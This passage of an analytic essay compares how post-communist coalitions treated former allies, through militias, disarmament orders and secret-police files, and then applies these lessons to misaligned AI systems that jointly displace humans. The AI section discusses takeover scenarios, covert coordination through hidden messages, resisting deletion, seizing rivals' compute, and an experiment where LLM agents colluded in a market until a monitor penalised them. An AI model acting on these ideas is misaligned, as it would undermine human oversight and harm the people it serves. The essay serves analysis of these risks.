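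War was arguably the underlying cause in the Caucasus. Kitovani's Guard had fought in South Ossetia, a region that was trying to leave Georgia, and Huseynov built his brigade on the Karabakh front. These commanders gained men, weapons and fame from war, and presidents could blame them for defeats. But Armenia fought on the other side of the Karabakh war, and its leaders did not overthrow each other in those years. Its new government had made the largest militia disarm in 1990. War therefore seems dangerous mainly because it creates armed factions, and a government that disarms them early may avoid being overthrown. War cannot explain the shelling in Moscow, which happened more than a year before Russia invaded Chechnya.

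Ethnic conflict alone is a weaker explanation. Czechs and Slovaks peacefully divided their state over nationality, and the deadly clashes between Romanians and Hungarians in Romania in March 1990 had little to do with the split in the Front. In Georgia, Gamsakhurdia and Kitovani fought on the same side against the South Ossetians before they fought each other. The ethnic wars mattered because they gave politicians troops they could use.

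The collapse of the Soviet Union left Georgia and Azerbaijan without a national army, whereas Poland and Czechoslovakia inherited armies with a working chain of command. Lithuania also had to start from nothing, which is why it had armed volunteers, but it avoided a civil war. A missing army therefore makes an armed faction more likely but does not make war inevitable. Having an army does not rule out fighting either, since former allies fought in Russia, which had inherited most of the Soviet army.

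The Small Arms Survey (2003) found that very few small arms were available in Georgia before the middle of 1991. Both sides acquired most of their heavy weapons after they had fallen out, as the Library of Congress also describes. The quarrel therefore helped to arm the factions, which makes it harder to treat weapons as the cause. But Kitovani could leave Tbilisi with thousands of men in August because Gamsakhurdia had already given him the Guard. In Azerbaijan, Huseynov also had his troops well before he fell out with Elchibey.

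Presidential power fits the cases in the table almost as well as the prospect of membership does. Gamsakhurdia, Elchibey and Yeltsin had all been directly elected to an office they could not share with a rival. So had Wałęsa, but he had to deal with a government that answered to the Sejm, and he could not dismiss parliament at will. Russia shows the danger most clearly, because president and parliament could both claim to be the highest authority and there was no court that both would obey. A strong presidency makes winning more valuable but does not give anyone troops, which may be why it led to bloodshed in only some of the countries that had one.

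Earlier experience of democracy explains the least. Czechoslovakia was a democracy for most of the time between the world wars, but military coups ended democracy in Poland and Lithuania in 1926. Georgia had a brief democratic republic from 1918 until the Red Army invaded in 1921. It would be hard to predict from these histories that Lithuanians would negotiate in 1993 and Georgians would not in 1991.

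### Three orders to disarm

Georgia, Azerbaijan and Lithuania are more closely comparable, because in each a crisis grew out of the government ordering armed men to hand over their weapons. Gamsakhurdia gave the order in August 1991, Elchibey in June 1993 and the Lithuanian government in September 1993. Lithuanians noticed the resemblance at the time and discussed what had just happened to Elchibey.

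The most obvious difference is size. Kitovani left with most of his country's army, and Huseynov's brigade was stronger than the force that Elchibey sent against it. The Lithuanian mutineers were about 150 men in a wood, with little chance of winning a fight unless the regular army joined them. Whether an armed faction could expect to win therefore matters more than whether a country had one.

The Lithuanian government also responded differently from Elchibey, who attacked first and lost. It offered the mutineers a safe way back, which made surrender more attractive than fighting. The group was so small that the government could safely be generous, but it could also have stormed the camp, which might have led other volunteers to join the mutineers in the woods.

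The attitude of the defeated politicians probably mattered as much. In Georgia, Sigua, a former prime minister, joined Kitovani and the rebels. In Lithuania, Vytautas Landsbergis, who had led Sąjūdis, defended the volunteers as an institution but said he feared Russia might use the mutiny as an excuse to send its troops back. According to *Litwa 1993*, fear of Russia also brought the two main political camps to a compromise on foreign policy by the end of the year. Some of Landsbergis's opponents later accused him of sponsoring the mutineers but did not prove it. He and his colleagues did not use the mutiny to return to power. They had seats in parliament and a new party, the Homeland Union, which won the next election, in 1996.

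## Were rivals pushed out through secret police files instead?

The secret police of every communist state left an archive, and a politician who wanted to be rid of a former ally in 1990 could use it instead of force, since the ally's name might be in it. Between 1990 and 1992, such records ended or interrupted the careers of opposition leaders in East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and in Poland a minister used them against the president. None of the accused had a trial first. These cases are probably the strongest evidence against the claim that the fronts broke up without purges.

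### What the files contained

Czechoslovakia's secret police, the StB, kept registers of names and held the reports in separate files. Jeri Laber of the human rights group Helsinki Watch wrote in The New York Review of Books in April 1992 that the registers listed about 140,000 agents, collaborators and contacts from four decades. An agent had normally agreed to inform, often in writing, and had chosen a code name. A "candidate" might be someone an officer only hoped to recruit.

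The registers survived better than the files. On 4 December 1989 Alojz Lorenc, a deputy interior minister, ordered the StB to discard compromising material. The department that dealt with internal enemies had 20,337 volumes in October and 2,189 by the end of January. Investigators could therefore find a name in a register and have no way to learn what the person had done. Some officers had also entered people they never recruited, to make themselves look busy.

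These details come from the Constitutional Court's judgment of 26 November 1992 on the country's screening law. The judges still considered the entries for agents fairly reliable, because officers had to meet each agent at least every three months and their superiors reviewed the cases every year. Laber trusted the entries less, because she thought the supporters of screening were relying on policemen whose job had been to lie.

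The StB had also planned to set its opponents against each other. A directive of 28 November 1989 told officers to compromise opposition figures in public and deepen personality clashes among them. The Court cited the directive to show that the new state needed protection, but it is just as good a reason to distrust accusations from the StB's own archive.

A leak could cause harm within a day. In April 1992 the security service gave the Czechoslovak parliament a list of journalists who had allegedly collaborated. Parliament voted to keep the list secret, but the press had it within an hour. Helsinki Watch reported that it named about 380 people, many of whom lost their jobs without any chance to challenge the list. Party leaders were even more exposed than journalists, because their colleagues had to consider the next election.

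### Five leaders

Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had defended East German dissidents, led Democratic Awakening, one of the opposition groups founded in the autumn of 1989. He at first denied having informed for the Stasi, the East German secret police, but resigned four days before the election of 18 March 1990, when documents from Rostock showed that he had. His party won 0.9 per cent of the vote. It later became clear that he had worked for the Stasi since the 1960s and had informed on his own clients. In 1996 a Berlin court gave him a suspended sentence for betraying two of them.

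Ibrahim Böhme led the East German Social Democrats in the same election and resigned about two weeks after it, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* published similar allegations. The writer Reiner Kunze found reports by Böhme in his own Stasi file and published extracts in 1990. The party expelled Böhme in 1992, though he denied the allegations until his death in 1999.

The accusations against both men were true, and neither was forced out by a former ally who controlled the police. East Germany still had a communist prime minister when the stories came out.

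Petar Beron, who chaired Bulgaria's Union of Democratic Forces, resigned on 4 December 1990 and admitted that he had been a police informer, according to a summary of press reports held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Filip Dimitrov replaced him a week later. Bulgarian National Radio reports that all the Union's member parties had informers and that Beron's exposure made its internal conflicts worse. Dimitrov was a compromise choice who did not sit in parliament, so it is hard to tell which faction gained from Beron's resignation, if any did. Beron later returned to parliament for another party and ran for president in 2006.

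Ján Budaj of Public Against Violence withdrew from politics on election night in June 1990, saying that the secret police had pressed him to cooperate in the 1970s. How much he had given the police is less well established than in the German cases. There was no screening law yet, but Šiklová notes in *Lustration or the Czech Way of Screening* that informal screening had begun before that election. Budaj was back in Slovak politics by the mid-1990s and was environment minister from 2020 to 2023.

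The fifth case is the only one in which former allies used a body of the state. Jan Kavan had emigrated to London, where he ran a press agency that published Czechoslovak dissidents and smuggled books to them. In 1990 he won a seat as a left-wing member of Civic Forum. Early the next year a parliamentary commission began checking deputies against the StB's records. It told those it found there that they could resign quietly or have their names read out. Kavan refused to resign. On 22 March 1991, a month after Civic Forum divided, his name was among ten read out in a session broadcast on television and radio. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that conversation afterwards paused briefly whenever anyone mentioned him.

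The StB had registered Kavan as a collaborator, code name Kato, from 1968 to June 1970. He had talked to Czechoslovak officials in London as a student, but said he had never knowingly collaborated. The commission had voted six to five to put him on its list, according to The Spectator (1992), which described the files as ammunition for political rivals to use against each other. An earlier article in the same magazine, *The Left Has Found a Martyr*, took the opposite view, pointing out that every party in parliament, including the Communists, sat on the commission, and that its task was to say who was registered, not who was guilty. That is accurate, but few people watching the broadcast are likely to have distinguished registration from guilt.

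Kavan took almost five years to clear his name. In February 1992 the interior ministry sent him a document clearing him, but Interior Minister Ján Langoš then cancelled it as a mistake. Kavan did not stand in the June election. By his account, the commission that heard appeals told him that October that it had already decided his case and did not need to hear him. The authorities exonerated him in January 1996, as NPR's *Czech Dissident* (1996) reported, after a court found that any cooperation had been unintentional. He became a senator that year and was foreign minister from 1998 to 2002, according to Memory of Nations, a Czech oral history project. The old accusations returned as soon as he took the post, as Prospect's *Letter from Prague* describes.

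### The screening law of October 1991

On 4 October 1991, parliament extended screening from its own members to officials. People who failed it were barred until the end of 1996 from senior posts in ministries, the army, the police, the courts, state broadcasting, universities and state-owned companies, including banks and railways. The law did not cover seats in parliament. The vote was very close, and many deputies who had spent their lives opposing the communists voted with them against the law.

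Ninety-nine deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Court in March 1992. Only 43 of them kept their seats in June, but the court still heard the case and upheld most of the law.

| Group barred in 1991 | After the ruling of November 1992 |
|---|---|
| StB officers | Still barred |
| Registered agents and informers, and people who lent the StB their flats | Still barred |
| Candidates, confidants and other "secret contacts" | No longer barred |
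| Communist Party officials from district level up | Still barred |
| Members of the People's Militia and of the committees that had purged workplaces | Still barred |

The Court removed the third group because the StB could have listed such people without their knowledge, and because officials had destroyed about two-thirds of the files that might have settled the matter. The commission that was supposed to identify knowing collaborators had finished about 300 cases and found knowing collaboration in 13. The Court abolished the commission too, partly because it included delegates of the interior and defence ministries and so was not independent. The Court also ended those ministries' right to exempt their own staff.

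By 7 September 1992 the interior ministry had issued 168,928 certificates, of which 15,424 were positive, meaning that the person was in the StB's records. Without the third group, 11,363 remained. The Court compared this with the country's 7.1 million workers and concluded that the law affected very few people. That comparison understates the law's reach, because the 11,363 were about 7 per cent of those screened. Helsinki Watch's separate count that month gives the same proportion. The figure also leaves out anyone who lost or gave up a post because they had been a party official, since the certificates covered only the secret police and former officials had to declare their own past. Alexander Dubček's estimate that the law would deprive a million people of their rights was far too high if he meant people who would lose a post.

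The law passed just over seven months after Civic Forum split, so it cannot have caused the split. Kopecek's *Dealing with the Communist Past* shows, however, that arguments about the communist past were already dividing the Forum. The Forum's successors did use the law in their fights with each other. Klaus's party supported it and dismissed the objections of Havel and Dienstbier, and Dienstbier called the anti-communists who had voted for it "right-wing Bolshevists" in spirit. *Velvet revolution shows an iron fist* (Low, 1991) reports that Petr Uhl, the former dissident who ran the state news agency, saw the law as part of the right's struggle with everyone else. Havel signed it while promising to seek amendments, which parliament never adopted.

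The Court had defended the law partly because it was temporary. The Czech parliament then extended it to 2000 over Havel's veto and later removed the time limit, as MELA Project's *Law N. 451 of 4 October 1991* (2019) records. Slovakia let it lapse in 1996.

### The list of June 1992 in Warsaw

Poland had no screening law when Jan Olszewski's government tried to expose informers. On 28 May 1992 the Sejm ordered the interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, to disclose which deputies, ministers and other senior officials the secret police's records listed as collaborators. On 4 June he gave the party leaders in parliament a list of 64 names and a separate list of two more, President Wałęsa and the speaker of the Sejm, Wiesław Chrzanowski. Chrzanowski's party belonged to the governing coalition, which suggests that Macierewicz had not simply picked out the government's enemies.

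The Sejm dismissed the government that night by 273 votes to 119. Olszewski's supporters have said ever since that frightened deputies were protecting themselves. Fear may well have hurried the vote, but Olszewski led a minority government, Wałęsa had already withdrawn his support, and a motion of no confidence had been pending for several days. On 19 June the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the Sejm's order to Macierewicz had been unconstitutional.

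Some evidence supported the accusation against Wałęsa. A screening court cleared him in 2000, but in 2016 investigators found secret police papers at the home of General Kiszczak, the former interior minister. Handwriting experts concluded the next year that Wałęsa had signed an agreement to inform in 1970, ten years before Solidarity existed, and had later signed receipts for money. Wałęsa says the papers are forged.

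In October 1992, under Hanna Suchocka's government, the state security office issued an internal instruction that permitted illegal surveillance of right-wing parties, including those of Olszewski and Jarosław Kaczyński. This was arguably worse than the list. Kaczyński and others alleged that officers also tried to break up these parties from within. In 2006, a court dropped the case against the officer in charge because too much time had passed. The targets had recently been Wałęsa's allies, and his opponents complained that the new state's police were treating them much as the old police had.

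### A purge by legal means?

In March 1992 the International Labour Organization objected that Czechoslovakia's law excluded people essentially for their political opinions, not for anything they had done against the state. Helsinki Watch wanted the law repealed, mainly because it judged people by membership in a category, without a hearing in which they could answer specific charges or explain what had happened to them. The group's April 1992 report warned of a "witch hunt", and the group found that some employers were already screening their staff even though the law did not cover them. Human Rights Watch later wrote that governments across the region often used such measures for "ulterior political purposes".

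Defenders of the law point out that, until the end of 1989, every important state post had gone to someone the Communist Party approved. The Constitutional Court held that a new democracy could ask its senior officials for loyalty, and that refusing someone a post is not a criminal punishment. Kosař (2008), in *Lustration and Lapse of Time*, accepts this justification for the early 1990s, since the Court had removed the worst parts of the law, but thinks it had lapsed by the time he wrote. His position seems right. It also shows why a time limit is poor protection when the people who benefit from a law can vote to extend it.

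None of these cases was a purge, if that means killing, jailing, exiling or banning former partners. The screening law kept people out of appointed offices but let them run for parliament. The Polish surveillance was illegal and directed at rivals, but it didn't remove any party from the ballot or send any leader to prison. Kavan's case comes closest to a purge. In November 1991 he told Green Left, in *A witch-hunt in Prague*, that he expected the authorities to drag out his case until nominations for the next election had closed. He was free to run in 1992, but a candidate whom parliament had named on television as a collaborator had little chance, so the accusation worked much like a ban for that one election.

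Using secret police files worked against one man, but Dienstbier's whole party lost its seats in 1992 because too few people voted for it. Its leaders had not been struck from any list. The courts limited the damage, though slowly. They removed the least reliable category from the Czechoslovak law, ruled against the Polish order after about three weeks, and in Bulgaria struck down a screening clause that parliament had attached to a banking law. Parliaments were less dependable. Czechoslovak deputies refused in March 1992 to publish the names of all collaborators, but deputies had also put Kavan on their list by a single vote.

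Newspapers printed unchecked, leaked names but also gave the accused somewhere to reply. Schnur and Budaj both fell within days of an election, when their parties had no time to weigh the evidence, but later elections gave Budaj, Beron and Kavan a way back. Accusers could return too, as Macierewicz did when he became Poland's defence minister in 2015 after losing his ministry in June 1992.

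## Could the same conditions exist among AI systems?

Suppose several misaligned AI systems with different aims would all gain from ending human control, so they cooperate and succeed. They then face one another without a shared obstacle, much as Wałęsa and Mazowiecki did in the spring of 1990.

Most writers on this subject ask whether AIs would ally against humans, or whether humans would survive if they did. Few ask how the allies would treat each other afterwards, and the fronts of 1989 do not appear in the main arguments. Applying the three conditions to AI systems therefore means extrapolating, partly from Eastern Europe and partly from arguments about other questions.

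### Would the systems ally at all?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI, expects the same conditions to exist among AI systems. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, he argues against the hope that people could control advanced AIs by playing them off against each other, for instance by making one supervise another. His main argument is that powerful parties, even ones that hate each other, can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weaker people whose resources they want, so their deals tend to leave the weak out. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations talk constantly, while the tribe sees each of them only occasionally, and they eventually combine against it.

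Ruthenis also describes stranger ways AI systems could form an alliance. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and act on a joint plan without communicating. They might hide messages in ordinary text. Or they might read each other's code and agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of all their aims.

Colonial history is better evidence that AI systems could form an alliance than that they would end it peacefully. European governments divided much of Africa by negotiation, but they remained rivals and went to war with each other in 1914. A commenter on Ruthenis's post similarly objects that the Axis powers of the Second World War formed a coalition out of necessity and would almost certainly have come into conflict if they had won. The commenter expects AIs that are partly aligned with people to form a more natural coalition, with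 humanity as its rallying point.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious about such an alliance. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AIs might behave well in training so as to gain power later, he writes that it would be a big problem if systems with different aims coordinated easily and by default, but he does not assume they would. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he describes how humans might lose control without any alliance. Companies and governments could each deploy a useful system because their rivals were doing so, and the bad behaviour of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single one caused. There would then be no negative coalition to break up, only several powers that had never agreed on anything. That seems a worse starting point than Civic Forum had, since its members had at least met with one another.

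### Could a losing system expect another chance?

AIs would not need parties or ballots to have something like elections. Przeworski's imaginary parties tossed a coin, but any procedure would work if it decided who controlled the shared resources and decided again on a known date. The loser must also believe it will still have a real chance on that date.

The Free Democrats could believe this in Hungary in 1990. They had lost to a party that would probably be about as strong four years later, and perhaps weaker after governing through a recession. An AI system could not assume the same of its rival. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AIs can replicate as easily as a person copies and pastes a file, and might improve their abilities very quickly. A winner that controlled most of the computing power could turn a narrow lead into an overwhelming one before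 the next contest.

Copying would also distort the vote, because if every copy had a vote, the result would mostly depend on who had obtained the most computers. Weighting votes by computing power instead would come closer to measuring real strength, but would give each system even more reason to seize the others' machines.

A simple calculation shows why rapid growth is dangerous even if both sides would be worse off fighting. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, imagine a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can then expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would do better to split the resources peacefully, as in Fearon's example of two parties deciding whether to accept elections.

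Suppose the two sides are AI systems, and one of them will soon have a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of winning a fight. The stronger system could then expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, from fighting and would not settle for less, which would leave the weaker one at most 28 per cent. If the weaker system attacks today, while the odds are still even, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. It would prefer a promise that the stronger system will never use its advantage, but it has no reason to trust such a promise.

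In Filan's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib says of humans and AIs that when one power is rising and another falling, the falling one has a stronger reason to start a fight now. He and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to reproduce without oversight, or to keep their affairs private, since a system could use privacy to build up hidden abilities. The same limits would make contests between AIs fairer, but once humans had lost control, some other authority would have to impose them.

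Deletion would be worse for a loser than anything the factions of 1990 and 1991 faced. Even UDF–Centre in Bulgaria, which had almost no electoral future, could continue in opposition. A system that expects deletion gains nothing by accepting defeat and has nothing more to lose by resisting, so even a slim chance of winning a fight would be worth taking. Salib and Goldstein argue similarly that, under present law, an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to fear from extra punishment.

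A more lenient winner could store a defeated system and restart it later, so the defeat would be reversible, unlike the hanging of Petkov by Bulgaria's communists. Salib mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of keeping the company's older model GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. Storage would do little for a system whose goal was to change the world rather than to survive. Leaving the loser some computing power to pursue its aims on a smaller scale would be closer to parliamentary opposition. Any such arrangement would require a winner willing to leave its rival able to recover.

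The allies would probably be patient, since a system that cared only about finishing today's task would gain nothing from a share of the world next year. Carlsmith is unsure how readily training would produce longer-term goals. He thinks goals may have no time limit unless somebody works to add one, but training also penalises a system that neglects its present task for a distant goal. Patience would not guarantee peace, since it also makes seizing power permanently more valuable, and an AI that did not age could hold power much longer than Klaus or Mečiar.

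### Who could enforce an agreement?

Humans are the obvious outside power for AI systems because they own the data centres, run the courts and can switch machines off. In this scenario they have just lost that control, so the alliance would have disempowered the party best placed to settle disputes between its members.

Salib and Goldstein explain that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the party that broke it would leave nobody who could sue. "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" Salib asked Filan. They were thinking of a war between humans and AIs, but two AIs would have the same problem after a takeover.

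If one of many AI systems attacked another, the rest might punish it. But they would have interests of their own, and outsiders do not always restrain a fight. Soviet officers in Georgia, for example, sold weapons to both sides. With only two or three large systems, there might be no outsider strong enough to restrain an attacker.

The systems might also build a joint successor to keep the peace among them. Ruthenis expects them to do this, and thinks they could use it to divide the gains fairly. He concedes that each system might try to sabotage the successor during construction to favour its own aims, but he expects them to overcome this, since humans sometimes manage to conclude treaties. If it worked, the successor would be a much stronger anchor than the EU, which was unwilling to suspend Slovakia's trade agreement, because the successor would hold the resources itself. But the systems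 would have to hand everything over before they could see whether it kept its promises, and a mistake might be impossible to correct.

AI systems that could inspect each other's minds might need less enforcement, because they could check whether a partner meant to keep a deal. Klaus could not do this with Mečiar. Ruthenis accepts that an AI's values may start out as unreadable arrays of numbers, and assumes that superintelligent systems would learn to specify them. That assumption seems reasonable for systems far beyond human ability, but much less so for systems only somewhat more capable than the people they displaced. Those might have to rely on reputation and guesswork, as politicians do.

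Developers could also build in the restraint beforehand. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that bargaining between several AIs could fail catastrophically even if each system did what its developers wanted. He thinks developers cannot safely leave this problem to the systems and are better placed to solve it themselves. One way would be to build separate but compatible systems that avoid costly conflict. Developers who had failed to give their systems the right aims might well fail at this too, but the two tasks are different, and a system could conceivably have the wrong aims and still be reliably averse to war.

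The lack of an anchor may matter less than it seems if AI systems, like the opposition coalitions of Central Europe, have no means of fighting each other.

### Would the weapons work on other AIs?

Salib and Goldstein list cyberattacks, bioterrorism and lethal drones among the means AIs might use against people. Some of these would be useless against another AI. The right-hand column below is mostly inference, although a critic of giving AIs legal rights has pointed out that AIs do not get sick.

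| Means | Use against humans | Use against another AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Kills or disables people | None, unless the rival relies on human workers |
| Persuading officials and voters | Gains power without force | None, once humans no longer decide anything |
| Cyberattack | Disrupts communications, money and supplies | Could disable the rival or take over its machines |
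| Armed drones | Kill people and hold territory | Could destroy data centres |
| Control of electricity | Stops most of the economy | Could switch the rival off |

AIs that gained control only by persuading people or becoming indispensable might therefore reach power without weapons they could use against each other. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees shows how this could start. He imagines scientists who breed chimps more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for their users, so people find it increasingly hard not to give them influence outside the laboratory, and the chimps don't need violence to get it.

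AI systems could not easily stay unarmed after winning. They would take over drones, networks and power stations, much as the fronts took over armies and police forces. But the officers in Warsaw and Prague belonged to no faction, whereas an AI system might fill every post in its security forces with copies of itself. Any large system that did this would almost be an armed faction like Kitovani's or Huseynov's.

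Copies might not stay loyal. Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs may have reasons not to copy themselves. One reason could be that a copy with a different job and different experiences might develop its own aims and become a rival. Disloyal copies would make a purge harder to carry out, but they would also create new factions.

Armed systems might still leave each other alone if each could do the other enough damage. Two AIs that depended on the same chip factories would both lose by bombing them. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs might eventually reach a balance like the one between superpowers, in which war is too destructive to contemplate. Salib himself mentions the Cold War's close calls and proxy wars, so it is not a very comforting precedent. And a mutiny as small as Lithuania's might soon grow among AIs that could copy themselves.

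### Why AIs might keep the law anyway

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the future with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and needs the locals to respect his property, but they don't have to share his values. Hanson thinks humans could live well among much more capable machines if the same law kept the peace among the machines and between machines and people. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts and treaties already let strangers live in peace, provided they can predict each other's behaviour and translate each other's languages.

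Hanson mainly wants to show that humans could be safe, but his argument depends on AIs wanting law for their own purposes. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post that takes up his idea, explains why they might. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the constant fighting hurts everyone. Under law, most of the group is ready to side with whoever is being robbed. To change this, a conspirator has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting him. Those he approaches must also consider that a majority that has looted one minority may loot them next.

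The same fear may have protected UDF–Centre in Bulgaria. None of this requires kindness, so it could apply to AIs, but the protection works only if power is spread widely. Three agents who together are as strong as everyone else could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could, according to the post. If a few companies built the leading AIs, the victors might be a very small group.

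The post also warns against an obvious dividing line between groups. Where there is one, people expect the majority to combine against the minority, and robbing the minority might not make anyone else feel unsafe. The post is concerned with the line between humans and AIs, but AIs could also be divided among themselves, since systems copied or developed from the same original model would be a ready-made faction. Wałęsa's and Mazowiecki's supporters had no such line between them. They came from the same union, sometimes the same prison, and a few changed sides.

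In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people should let AIs own property and make contracts. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. If it is allowed to buy wire and sell its work, it can make them openly. Stealing would risk getting it shut down, and then it could make none. He thinks this would restrain most systems, though not every possible one.

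Salib and Goldstein turn a similar idea into a model. Under current law, AI companies own their systems and may switch them off or retrain them, so a misaligned AI has reason to attack first, and humans have reason to expect it. A promise to leave the AI alone would not help much, because humans could break it later, but ordinary contracts would. For example, people might sell an AI computing time in return for a cancer treatment. The deal is small enough for a court to enforce, both sides gain, and they can trade again. If trade can continue indefinitely, its total value may exceed what either side could win in a war.

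The model shares two features with 1989 that seem to favour peace, repeated dealings and a next round to wait for, but they do not guarantee it. Each side should cooperate if it expects the other to, but attack if it expects an attack. Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee a date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would reason backwards from it and fight now. Salib and his co-author also accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade.

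Two AI systems with different aims might well trade, for example if one needed more chips and the other more energy. But if one could seize the other's chips and run copies of itself on them, it would gain a workforce without having to bargain. A human could not replace a trading partner so easily. Trade might therefore be a weaker reason for peace between AIs than between people, even if AIs traded more.

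One critic answers Barnett by imagining an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease and might do so despite a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Barnett had cited an article by Fearon to show that rational rivals fight because bargaining fails, not because they want different things. The critic replies that the bargain here would be extortion, since the AI would be asking people to pay it not to release the disease and could ask for far more five minutes later. The critic also thinks Barnett underestimates how much an economy relies on the ordinary human wish to fit in.

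The factions of Solidarity and Civic Forum shared a language, a church or a set of friends, and people in both countries would have been ashamed to see Havel's ministers jail one another. It is hard to say how much these ties and this shame helped prevent purges, because the factions also lacked troops. AIs trained on human writing might pick up some of the same inhibitions, but a system that had kept them would perhaps have been less likely to join in displacing humans.

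### Rules that leave humans out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments like Hanson's. They think building superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They doubt that there will be several AIs of comparable strength, since one might get far enough ahead to control everything. Even if there were several, and they kept property rules among themselves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the rules need not cover people, just as humans did not extend their own elaborate property law to the dodo.

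Hanson might answer that an AI seen robbing humans would look like a thief to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. They also ask readers to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. It is a fairly safe guess that the human residents would eventually take over, though nobody could predict when.

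Their reply is about human safety, and it leaves open a peaceful outcome among the AIs. Systems that could verify each other's honesty would have a better way to keep agreements than Poland's parties had. If they merged their aims in a joint successor, they would not split at all. Their alliance would then no longer be a negative coalition, because its members would share a common programme, which Civic Forum never had.

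Carlsmith's discussion of sharing power suggests a reason for doubt. He accepts that humans might reach a compromise with misaligned AIs, but points out that the AIs would still have incentives to gain more power. AIs would presumably have the same incentives in dealing with each other until a merger was complete. Until then, much would depend on how far the AIs trusted each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ways to build that trust, but without evidence yet that they would work.

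### What would put humans in the communists' position?

The communists of 1989 are the nearest equivalent to the displaced humans in this scenario, and they did well. They stayed legal, and most were soon back in office. They had three advantages that humans might lack. They negotiated while they still commanded the police and the army. Their votes counted as much as anyone else's. And the victors could not clearly separate them from the rest of the population, since millions of ordinary people had belonged to the party or worked for the state.

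Humans could copy the first of these by bargaining early. Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs private rights before dangerous systems appear, partly to show that humans mean to cooperate. They would also find ways to make AIs lose more by attacking. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help. So would a device that crippled the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since humans could live without those chips more easily than AIs could.

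Votes would be harder to keep, because AIs could enlarge the electorate by copying themselves and would soon reduce humans to a tiny minority. Humans would then need some other way to be useful. Salib and Goldstein look to comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to spend an hour on her taxes, even if she could do them in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to let them starve. Filan adds that the wages might be too low to live on, and Salib agrees that this could happen.

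*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs through a wide variety of machines and human–machine combinations, and through trade and friendships across that line. The worst approach, according to the paper, would be to give humans and AIs separate laws from the start.

Poland's round table supports that advice, although the comparison is loose. The communists soon lost the special protections they had bargained for, but they kept the right to run in elections on the same terms as everyone else, which the winners of 1989 also needed for themselves.

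## What do experiments with AI agents show about rules that restrain rivals?

Nobody has seen AI systems defeat a common opponent and then deal with one another, so arguments about how they would behave rely on theory and human history. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers published several experiments in which AI agents with separate goals played games under different rules. The agents were language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In each round, a model read the rules and a record of earlier rounds, then replied with a move.

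### A market with and without an enforcer

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put AI agents in charge of two firms in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their combined output sets the price. They took the set-up from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms could each make two goods. When each firm could make a different one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, Lin's agents soon divided the market, although they could not talk to each other and nobody had told them to collude.

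A calculation with Lin's numbers shows why. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm spends 40 to make a unit of its cheaper good and 50 to make a unit of the other. If both firms compete in both goods, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each keeps to its cheaper good, their most profitable price is 70 and each earns 1,800, at their customers' expense.

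Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules and tried to make a profit. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a written ban on collusion and market division, but nothing enforced it. The third added a monitoring program that looked for signs of collusion in the market's public record. Its penalties rose from warnings to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market for a few rounds. A firm that returned to competing could work off its penalties. The program never altered a firm's decision, so it could influence the agents only by penalising some decisions and telling them so.

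The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against the other two, and each of the six pairings played 15 times under each regime. The researchers scored every run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, relative to the levels expected under competition. A score of 4 meant severe collusion, such as specialisation more than 150 per cent above the competitive level.

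| Result over 90 runs per regime | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

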